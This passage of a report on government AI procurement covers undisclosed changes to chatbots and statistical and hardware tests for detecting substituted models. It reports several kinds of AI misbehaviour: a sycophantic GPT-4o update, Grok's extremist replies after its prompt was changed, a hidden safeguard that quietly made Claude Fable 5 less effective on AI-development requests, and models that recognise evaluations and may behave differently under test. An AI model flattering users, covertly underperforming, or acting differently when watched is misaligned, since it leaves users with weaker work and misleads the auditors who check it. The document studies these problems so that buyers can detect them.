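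The repair made further changes under the same name. Someone who asked ChatGPT the same question four times could have received an answer from the old model on Wednesday, the new model on Saturday, the new model with different instructions early on Monday, and the old model again the following Wednesday.

OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, so a contract that required notice of material changes probably would not have produced a warning. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to test for sycophancy before release.

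### Grok's instructions and its federal contracts

In February 2025, users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could find it because xAI let anyone read the prompt. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI engineer blamed a new employee and said the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

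The next change was much more obvious, and users noticed it the same day. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed Grok's prompt on X without authorization, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had only asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The company confirmed the change late on May 15. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and have a team monitor its answers around the clock, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

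Less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to other code restored old instructions for Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and not worry about offending people who were "politically correct". Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI saw the replies the next morning and disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours. Its engineers found the harmful lines through experiments that included removing parts of the instructions. The company apologized late on July 11, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

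Publishing the prompt made the February change easy to catch. It would be less useful for catching a change like the one in July, because a published file may leave out instructions that other software adds. A buyer that wants to inspect a prompt should ask for the complete text the model receives.

The Defense Department gave xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each that same July, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. GSA had planned to offer Grok to civilian agencies, but the deal reportedly fell through after the July replies. GSA's AI safety team then tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systemic bias, tried to reproduce the failures and looked for their cause. After reviewing the results, the office of GSA's chief data officer decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines. FedScoop's *xAI strikes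 GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025) quotes an official as saying that GSA was "continuously monitoring and conducting safety benchmarks".

The agreement, announced on September 25, offered Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast to each agency for 42 cents until March 2027 (GSA, 2025). It identifies the product by model name, but the May and July failures came from instructions written for the version on X. An agency's copy could have different instructions and never show those faults, or it could develop different ones. GSA's tests were a sensible check on the model, but they could not show how Grok would behave after later changes to its instructions.

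Different parts of the government reached different conclusions about Grok. In 2026, GSA was still keeping Grok off its USAi platform, largely because of safety concerns, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). The Pentagon had agreed to allow Grok in classified systems, reportedly despite concerns at GSA and the National Security Agency (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Around the end of August, the Pentagon added approved versions of Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, DefenseScoop (2026) reported.

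### Faults in serving Claude

The Claude problems of August and September 2025 were harder to notice and lasted much longer. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run the models:

| Fault | Began | What users could see | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | August 5 | Worse answers, intermittently | September 4 |
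| A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the choice of words | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | September 2 |
| New code exposed a fault that sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | August 25 or 26 | Worse answers, mainly from Claude Haiku 3.5 | September 4 to 12 |

The second and third faults were in the software and settings that turn a model's calculations into text, so a fingerprint of the weights file would have matched throughout.

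Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic initially could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. On September 9, five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic used *Model output quality* (2025) to confirm two of the faults and thank users for detailed reports that had helped isolate them. It published the technical account on September 17, around the time the last repairs reached all servers.

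The routing fault initially affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. Complaints rose sharply, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the traffic change. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

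Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. The company has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of the systems that serve customers.

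The effect also depended on which platform hosted the model. The routing fault affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and fewer than one in 250,000 on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect either platform. If the vendor of the benefits agency's claims tool accessed Claude through Bedrock, the agency would hardly have noticed anything, while a vendor that bought the same model directly from Anthropic might have received many complaints.

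Claude Code's behavior also changed in spring 2026, although Anthropic had changed neither the models nor the API. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, and it reversed the change after 34 days. On March 26 a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some conversations, and Anthropic fixed it after 15 days. On April 16 the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the model's answers. This contributed to worse code, and Anthropic removed the line after 4 days.

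According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company's internal use and evaluations did not at first reproduce these problems either. The prompt change had passed several weeks of testing. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3 percent drop. The company credited users' reports with leading it to the faults.

Some users accused Anthropic of making the changes quietly. Anthropic disputed this and pointed to its published explanation (Fortune (2026)). It had told users about the lower reasoning setting, which was a deliberate change, in a message inside the product. It could not have warned them about the later bug because it did not know it had introduced it.

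### Disclosed routing in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards that send some requests to a different model. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If they flag it as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as its next most capable model and said the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

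When Anthropic's own apps switch a flagged request to a weaker model, they disclose it with a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. A buyer who knows these rules can test both models and decide whether the weaker one is good enough.

Fallback works differently for a company that builds Fable 5 into its own software. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company must turn fallback on and configure it, and until then receives a refusal with a reason. The vendor of the claims tool would therefore know about the routing, but the caseworkers would learn of it only if the vendor told them. If it didn't, the model could change without the agency's knowledge, even though the developer had fully disclosed the routing.

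This could matter even for disability claims. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including attached files, and the biology safeguards cover many requests about toxicology and drug design. A claimant's toxicology report might conceivably trigger them. The agency should ask the vendor to record which model answered each request and to include some claims with complicated medical evidence in the test set.

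Fable 5 launched with another safeguard. When users asked for help developing advanced language models, the system was to make Claude less effective without telling them. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. According to the passage of the card quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would not switch to another model in these cases, so a check of which model had answered would still have found Fable 5.

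Researchers and developers objected within hours, after people found the paragraph in the system card, a disclosure that exposed the practice faster than testing could have. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologized the next day and agreed to make the safeguard visible. The company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company conceded that it had made the wrong tradeoff.

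A government buyer needs to know whether a poor answer reflects the model's limits or a decision to hold something back, so the argument for hidden safeguards is weak for that buyer. The argument does have some merit, because a person trying to misuse a model can learn from each refusal.

Fable 5 kept its name through later changes as well. Anthropic suspended it on June 12, after the US government imposed export controls on it, and restored it on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked more harmless coding requests than before (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). On August 6 the company updated the biology classifier on its own platforms, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's services to follow. Until then, two agencies using Fable 5 through different hosts could have had different requests blocked. Both changes were public, but an agency could tell which rules applied only if it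 knew which host its vendor used.

### The America.gov chatbot

The US government launched a chatbot on September 29, 2026, to help people find federal information on America.gov. At first it contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election. It then stopped answering certain political questions, though it still contradicted him on other subjects. News of the change was out by October 1, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

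The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered. If it had, the case would be quite different from a vendor secretly replacing a model, because the government was the customer and could legitimately have asked for new instructions. Outsiders can compare Tuesday's answers with Wednesday's, but they need the contract, the prompt history or an official explanation to know who ordered the change. A purchasing authority should record the changes it requests, or it may later mistake one for a breach by the vendor.

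### Checks of the name and monthly tests

Suppose the agency checks the model name daily and asks the product the same 500 questions on the first of each month. The table shows estimates of how these checks would have performed if the agency had been using the affected product.

| Change | Time until somebody noticed | Duration | Name check | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | At most 3 days | About 5 days | No | Only with good timing and questions on flattery |
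| Grok, May 2025 | Less than a day | Hours | No | Very unlikely |
| Grok, July 2025 | About half a day | 16 hours | No | Very unlikely |
| Claude's routing fault, 2025 | Possibly days; about three weeks until Anthropic investigated | 30 days | No | Unlikely at first, plausible at the peak |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning setting, 2026 | Soon after the change | 34 days | No | Plausible with difficult coding tasks |
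| Fable 5's visible routing | Disclosed at launch | Continuing | Yes, if the log names the model that answered | Yes, with questions on the affected subjects |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | Hours, from the system card | Days | No | Almost certainly not |
| America.gov's political answers | At most about 2 days | Unknown | Probably not | Only with political questions and an earlier baseline |

The name check would have caught only the routing that Anthropic deliberately labels. It would still be useful when a vendor openly moves to a new version but forgets to tell the agency.

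Monthly tests can miss short faults. A test on one day a month has about a one in six chance of falling within a five-day fault like GPT-4o's, and about a one in 45 chance of falling within Grok's 16-hour fault in July. The agency could instead ask about 17 of its 500 questions each day, which would cost little more once the process was automated. Seventeen answers would be enough to reveal a chatbot that brought up South Africa in reply to everything, but the agency would have to combine several weeks of answers to detect smaller changes.

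Claude's routing fault lasted long enough for a monthly test to run during it. When the fault affected 0.8 percent of requests, though, only about four of the 500 questions would have gone to the wrong servers, and Claude might well have answered those correctly. At the 16 percent peak, about 80 questions would have gone to the wrong servers, but the peak lasted only an hour. Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have affected about one request in 3,300, nearly all of them about AI development, which a benefits agency has no reason to ask about.

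The questions also have to cover the behavior that changes. The agency probably wouldn't think to test a claims tool for flattery, but it could include a question in which a caseworker gets a date wrong and asks the tool to confirm it. A sycophantic model would be more likely to agree. OpenAI had many more tests than a benefits agency could afford, but it still lacked one for sycophancy.

In most of these cases users noticed the change before the developer did, or at about the same time. Caseworkers' reports could therefore help an agency detect changes, but a few hundred caseworkers, each reading different claim files, would be much less likely to recognize a pattern than the users in these cases. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the flattering update, and Grok posted its replies in public. Claude's routing fault took weeks to isolate even with millions of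 users. These delays are also only for changes that somebody eventually noticed, so the typical delay for all changes could be much longer.

### A bad model and a changed model

A model can pass its approval tests and later behave badly even if no one has changed it. In early 2026, Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent. Lawfare argues that this was foreseeable because technical experts and civil society groups had warned the White House about weaknesses in Grok's protections. An agency that checked only for changes could have missed the danger, because the weaknesses may have been there when it approved the model. Under federal guidance, agencies should reassess a system that presents a serious risk rather than rely on its earlier approval.

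A repair can also change a model's answers. When Anthropic fixed the word-selection fault in 2025, it replaced a fast approximate method with an exact one and warned that answers could differ slightly from before. A sensitive comparison with July's answers might have flagged the repaired Claude as changed even though it worked properly, and an agency that treated every difference as a failure would then have penalized the repair.

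The benefits agency therefore needs both an error limit and a baseline. If the tool exceeds the limit, the agency can demand a correction whether or not the vendor has changed anything. If the tool stays within the limit but its answers have shifted from the baseline, caseworkers can usually keep using it while the agency asks the vendor what changed. The vendor may have made a harmless repair, or switched to a better model from a company or country that the contract excludes.

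## Experiments on detecting a substituted model

Since 2024, computer scientists have been testing ways to tell from a model's answers whether it has been replaced, even when the substitute's answers are just as good. Their methods usually detect a complete replacement, but do worse when the substitute handles only a small share of requests or when an honest company runs the right model in an unusual way.

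### The basic test

If the contract names a model and the agency has access to a copy it trusts, the agency can send the same prompts to that copy and to the vendor's service, then test whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from one model. It needs many answers because a language model's wording is partly random. The same model may begin one summary with "The claimant reports" and another with "According to the file." But how often each opening appears is fairly stable for a given model and differs between models.

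The test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing is wrong. Here the null hypothesis is that the service gives every answer with the same probability as the trusted copy:

P(*y* | *x*) = Q(*y* | *x*), for every prompt *x* and answer *y*,

where P stands for the trusted copy and Q for the service. The auditor rejects this hypothesis if the answers would be very unlikely under it. The false-alarm rate is how often the test rejects it for an honest service, and auditors usually cap this at 5 or 1 percent. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is how often the test rejects it when the vendor really has substituted a model. A stricter cap on false alarms lowers the detection rate too, unless the auditor collects more answers. A service can also pass because the auditor collected too few, so a pass does not prove that the vendor is honest.

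### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the problem in this form and proposed a test that needs only text. It takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token, meaning a word or piece of a word. It then calculates a distance:

D = (agreement within P) + (agreement within Q) − 2 × (agreement between P and Q).

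For example, suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 14, and an answer from the trusted copy and one from the service agree at 9. Then D is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9), or 8. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

To find out whether 8 is unusually large, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate D. If only 3 of 1,000 such shuffles give a distance of 8 or more, chance alone would produce a distance that large about 0.3 percent of the time.

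In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages and collected about ten continuations of each. With false alarms capped at 5 percent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent against versions of a model that had lower numerical precision or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). Complete swaps were easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap in every trial, except swaps between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three in four.

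They then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's services failed every test, and some services were as far from the published weights as an entirely different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose services all passed. The paper discloses the connection.)

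The test could not show why the eleven services differed. A host that compressed the model, added a watermark or got a setting wrong could fail just like one that served another model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would alter the answers.

### Why honest hosts of the same model differ

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. When two candidates for a model's next token are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one it picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the two answers may soon have little in common.

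Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much the serving program affects a model's scores. They ran five open-weight models on five popular serving programs and a reference program, with the same weights, prompts, settings and hardware. They set the models to always pick the most likely token, which removes the deliberate randomness. In the most extreme case, the score of one small DeepSeek model on a set of school math problems still ranged from 61.9 to 78.5 percent, depending only on the serving program. On the same problems, the scores of three Qwen models moved by less than half a point. Some of the variation came from default settings that a host could correct, and some came from rounding.

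In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) tested commercial hosts of the same open-weight model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to compression and to the low-level software on the hosts' chips.

An agency that tests for any difference will therefore accuse honest vendors, and collecting more answers makes false accusations more likely because the test then picks up smaller differences. The agency first has to decide which differences the contract allows. If the vendor may compress the model, the trusted answers should include some from a compressed copy. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale by accepting a service that matched Meta's weights at either of two levels of precision.

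### When the substitute answers only some requests

A vendor can save money by sending a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model and the rest to the one in the contract. The service then gives a mixture of answers:

Q = (1 − ε) × P + ε × R,

where R is the substitute and ε is its share of the requests. If ε is 5 percent, any average that the auditor calculates moves only one-twentieth as far as it would under a complete replacement. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so the auditor needs about 20 × 20, or 400, times as many to see the shift.

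The auditor needs fewer prompts if the substitute sometimes gives an answer that the named model almost never gives. Counting these telltale answers takes only about 20 times as many prompts as it would if the substitute had completely replaced the named model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin derive both rules and show that the one requiring fewer prompts applies only when the two models differ enough to produce telltale answers.

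The 2024 test uses averages, and replacing only some of the answers defeats it fairly easily. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from two large Llama models with answers from compressed copies. When the compressed copy supplied 20 percent of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about 5 percent of the time, no more often than it would flag a service that made no substitutions. With smaller models, the test mostly missed the compressed copy even when that copy supplied every answer.

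Cai and colleagues also tried simpler checks. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version of a model did no better than chance at telling a compressed copy from the original. Asking the model to identify itself revealed its family and developer, but almost never its size or precision. Compression also barely changed scores on standard benchmarks. However, compressed copies are the hardest substitutes to detect, and a compressed copy of the right model would not breach a condition on the supplier or the country of origin.

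### API-TAIL and its honest hosts

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents the most thorough recent test, which allows for both honest variation and partial substitution. The auditor needs the named model's weights but only text from the service. The test has three steps.

The auditor first feeds each of the service's answers through its own copy of the named model and measures how surprising the answer is to that model. The surprise of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. The score for the whole answer is

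z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation,

so an ordinary answer scores near zero, and a score above 3 is rare.

Next, the auditor adjusts the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, until the batch's scores center on zero. If an honest host uses unusual settings, they tend to shift all the scores together, and this step removes most of that shift. If the host has substituted another model, a few answers still look strange at any temperature.

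Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if the count is higher than genuine copies of the model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

Mei and colleagues tried this on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, using 143,955 answers collected from commercial services. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent at any of 26 ordinary honest services. To measure detection, they mixed real answers from cheaper models with answers from the advertised model. The table gives some detection rates for audits of 200 requests, using the longer answers and default settings that a typical user would get.

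| Named model | Substitute | 5% of requests replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

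These results are encouraging for conditions on a model's origin. A vendor that breaks such a condition will often use a model from another family, such as a DeepSeek model in place of Google's Gemma, and the test caught that swap almost every time. The test did badly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and it almost never detected that release when the answers came from the developer's own platform, even in audits of 400 requests. A developer that quietly kept serving last year's version to some customers might pass the test.

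The test is also cheap. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in charges from the service and used two to eight minutes of graphics processor time.

Mei and colleagues compared their method with the 2024 test and with one that Zhu, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). The 2025 test sends each prompt once to the service and many times to a local copy of the named model, then ranks the service's answer among the local ones by how predictable each answer is. If both are the same model, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest. Zhu and colleagues found this test stronger than the 2024 test in their own experiments. When Mei and colleagues set both older tests to tolerate the same range of honest configurations as their own method, neither detected a 10 percent substitution in 200 short requests. This comparison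 comes from the developers of a competing method and uses adapted versions of the older tests, but it still suggests that detection rates measured against a single perfect reference are too optimistic for real hosts.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin instead ask models for random digits or strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each tends to produce some answers more often than others. The auditor builds a library of responses from the named model and likely substitutes, then calculates in advance how many requests the audit will need. Seventeen commercial models give 272 possible pairings of a named model with a substitute. For 218 of these, 80 requests were enough to detect a substitute handling 30 percent of traffic, with a detection rate of 85 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent. The other 54 involved models that were closely related or had no distinctive response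 patterns. If the substitute was in the library, the method could also identify it and estimate its share of traffic to within about 4 percentage points, which would help an agency calculate damages.

### Token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. Each response then gives the auditor much more information, because the auditor can read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from many samples.

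*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a service the prompt "x" and asks for a single token in reply. The token probabilities it returns vary a little between identical requests, so the method compares their averages over two periods. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the 2024 test and $332 for a small set of benchmark questions.

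They then monitored 189 services from ten companies every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes that no one had announced. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected stability because the weights are public. They found no changes in 19 services from OpenAI. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter said it makes changes regularly.

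The method suits an agency that wants an early warning, but it can't tell a new model from new server software. Its main limitation is access to token probabilities. Only 23 percent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned them. Anthropic's did not as of March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. An agency could ask for token probabilities in the contract, which would require little of a willing vendor if its host already provides them.

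### Closed models from resellers

For a closed model such as Claude or GPT-5, the auditor can pay for trusted answers from the developer's own service and compare the reseller's answers with them.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which resell many companies' models through one connection. They asked 55 questions about math, science, recent events and geography, and trained a classifier for each model on features such as the length of its reasoning and whether the answer was right. On OpenAI's own service, the classifier recognized 97 percent of GPT-5's answers. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13 to 97 percent. One gateway charged 63 percent more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied, although 90 percent of its answers looked like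 GPT-4o's. Because checking the bill and checking the model can give different results, an agency should do both.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested eight models at each of three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models in places where the developers don't. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed an identification test. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran most of the shadow APIs the researchers found, so the failure rate is weak evidence about established federal vendors.

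The results also show that a model's identity and its quality need separate tests. All three services seemed to serve the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet it answered only about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, against 84 percent on Google's own service. One service, by contrast, seemed to have replaced GPT-4o mini with a small Qwen model, which scored 43 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the real model's 45 percent. An agency that tested with only the science questions would have missed the swap, but a set of competition math problems separated the two models clearly, at 3 and 14 percent.

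Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked their methods on six services they had set up themselves, so they knew which model each one ran. The identification test wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. The 2024 test wrongly flagged about 5 percent of honest cases and missed 19 percent of substitutions.

*KBF* (2026) tests for substitution with questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The auditor stores the official model's answers and asks the reseller the same questions. A binomial test then gives the probability that an honest reseller would produce at least as many mismatched answers as the auditor found.

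None of these comparisons can detect a substitution by the developer itself. If OpenAI changed GPT-5 without renaming it, the official service and the reseller would change together, and the reseller would still pass the test. To detect the change, the agency would need dated answers from before it.

### Testing the claims tool

The methods differ in what the auditor must have and what the service must return:

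| Method | Trusted reference | What the service must return | Usable on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from the weights, the official service or an earlier date | Text, with several answers per prompt | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | The weights | Text | No |
| Mei and colleagues | The weights | Text | No |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | Responses from the named model and likely substitutes | Random digits or strings | Yes |
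| Chauvin and colleagues | The service's own earlier responses | Token probabilities | Yes, if the service returns them |
| *KBF* | Answers from the official service | Answers to factual questions | Yes |

All of these experiments tested services that give fairly direct access to a model. The claims tool is harder to test, for the same reasons that lineage tests are harder on finished products, and methods that need random digits, trivia or token probabilities may not work on it at all.

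A system prompt alone could make a comparison with the bare model unreliable. Mei and colleagues set aside one Qwen service that was documented as adding its own system prompt. Their test flagged this service in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with longer ones. The test could similarly flag a vendor that supplies the right model inside a finished product.

One option is for the agency to run the named model through the developer's own service, using the vendor's complete system prompt and settings and the same past claims the tool received. Any remaining difference is then much more likely to come from the model. This works only if the vendor shares every instruction that the model normally gets.

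The agency can also compare the tool's later output with its earlier output. During the pilot, it could submit 25 old claims ten times each and save the 250 summaries, then repeat this later and apply the 2024 test to the two sets. This requires no knowledge of the model. But the test would also flag an edited prompt or new server software, and it cannot show whether the tool ran the right model at the start. It makes sense to check the model's identity once during the pilot and to use the saved summaries afterward, under the testing right in GSA's clause.

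If the vendor stores answers to save money, ten identical requests may return the same stored summary ten times. The agency can avoid this by submitting 250 different claims once each, but the 2024 test would then need a different way of comparing answers.

A dishonest provider may treat audits differently from ordinary traffic, so passing an audit is weaker evidence when the provider has a strong reason to cheat. Recent models also show signs of recognizing evaluations, so their answers to test questions may not represent their everyday behavior. Even when the provider is honest, a pass covers only the period of the test, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say of their own results.

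### How many probes

Suppose the claims vendor sends 5 percent of requests to a barred model. The agency has a probe, a prompt to which that model gives a telltale answer 20 percent of the time. The chance that any one probe both reaches the barred model and exposes it is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent. The chance of at least one telltale answer in 300 probes is

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

With 300 probes, the agency has about a 95 percent chance of at least one hit. If the barred model handled only 1 percent of requests, the agency would need about 1,500 probes for the same chance.

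This assumes that the permitted model never gives the telltale answer. Suppose it does so once in 1,000 times. An honest vendor would then have about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one hit in 300 probes, which is far too high for an accusation. If the agency required two hits instead, the false-alarm rate would fall to about 4 percent, but the detection rate would fall to about 84 percent. With 600 probes and a requirement of three hits, the agency would detect the substitution about 96 percent of the time and falsely accuse an honest vendor about 2 percent of the time. More probes can thus make up for the detection lost to a stricter rule, provided the agency knows how often the permitted model gives the telltale answer. It has to measure that rate beforehand on a trusted copy with the same system prompt.

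### How many false alarms

Suppose a purchasing authority tests 2,000 products, 20 of which contain a noncompliant model. A test with a 95 percent detection rate finds 19 of them. Any of the other 1,980 products that it flags are false alarms. Suppose also that staff spend 40 hours on each flagged product, requesting records, questioning the vendor and examining the configuration. At $100 an hour, each follow-up costs $4,000.

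| | 1% false-alarm rate | 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Noncompliant products found | 19 | 19 |
| Compliant products flagged | About 20 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 49% | About 9% |
| Cost of following up all flags | $156,000 | $868,000 |
| Cost per noncompliant product found | About $8,200 | About $45,700 |

Testing costs much less than investigation. At the 16 cents that Mei and colleagues paid for each of their most expensive audits, the charges for testing all 2,000 products would be $320, although preparing a reference for each product would cost more. The authority should therefore spend more on testing if that reduces the number of false alarms.

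The authority could, for instance, test the 217 flagged products again with the 1 percent test. If the errors in the two tests were independent, about 18 noncompliant products and only two compliant ones would still be flagged, and following them up would cost $80,000. But the errors often have a lasting cause. A compliant product that failed because its vendor uses an unusual system prompt will probably fail each time the test is repeated. The second test should therefore use a different method or a reference that includes the vendor's prompt.

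Frequent testing also increases the number of false alarms. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, 12 independent monthly tests would give a compliant product about an 11 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Across 1,980 compliant products, the authority would handle about 238 false alarms a year, at a cost of $950,000. Chauvin and colleagues, who tested every hour, avoided this problem by counting a change only if the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and was also large in absolute terms. A purchasing authority that tests monthly could similarly wait for two failures in a row before contacting a vendor, though it would then learn of some swaps a month later.

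A failed test would rarely be enough to end a contract. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that even a match with a specific other model is evidence, but not proof, that the service is running that model. The agency can still use the result to justify asking for cloud bills, request logs and configuration history.

### Hardware-backed attestation

The processor that runs a model can also produce evidence of what it is running. This kind of attestation relies on a trusted execution environment rather than a vendor's signed statement. Such an environment is a protected area of a chip whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Cai and colleagues describe how a host could build a language model service this way.

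When the server starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. It puts the fingerprint in a report and signs the report with a key that the buyer can trace to the chip's manufacturer. The program that serves the model then calculates the fingerprint of the weights file and checks it against the one recorded for that model's name. The program also creates its own encryption key inside the protected area, so the buyer can confirm that its connection ends there and not at another machine. The buyer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those it expects. The buyer or an independent expert has to be able to read the serving program's code to know what it does, so Cai and colleagues say the code should be public.

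If everything matches, the buyer has strong evidence that this software used these weights to answer its requests. That would fix a weakness in the automated checks under FedRAMP 20x, where the vendor's own engineers write the software that takes the readings. The buyer still has to trust the company that made the chip.

Anyone can calculate an open-weight model's expected fingerprint from the public file. The developer of a closed model can publish the fingerprint and keep the weights private. The agency can then confirm that it is getting the same file as last month, but it has to trust the developer about what the file contains, including whether the model was built on a Chinese one.

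Attestation also does not show whether the model behaves well, and it covers the system prompt only if the hardware measures the prompt. The agency would still need its error limit and test questions.

The claims tool has a further gap, because the caseworker's request goes to the vendor's server before it reaches the host. The host's report shows the vendor what ran on the host's machine, but it doesn't show the agency that the vendor sent every claim to the host. To close this gap, the vendor's server would also have to run in a protected area, with software that the agency or an assessor had examined.

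The protection seems to slow the model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the protection cut output from 971 tokens a second to 943, or about 3 percent. With one request at a time, it cut output by about 15 percent. The wait for the first token grew by 9 to 16 percent, or at most 11 milliseconds. Commercial hosts serve many users at once, so their slowdown is probably closer to 3 percent. A large model that runs across many chips could slow down by a different amount.

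The necessary hardware is on the market in 2026. Nvidia supports protected computing on its Hopper and Blackwell chips, and the host also needs a compatible main processor from Intel or AMD. Cai and colleagues consider adoption the main barrier, since a provider has to set up the system, publish the code and agree to issue the reports. An agency can run a statistical test without the provider's help, but attestation requires the provider's cooperation, so the agency has to ask for it before signing. It would be easiest to start with a product built on an open-weight model, because the agency could calculate the expected fingerprint itself.
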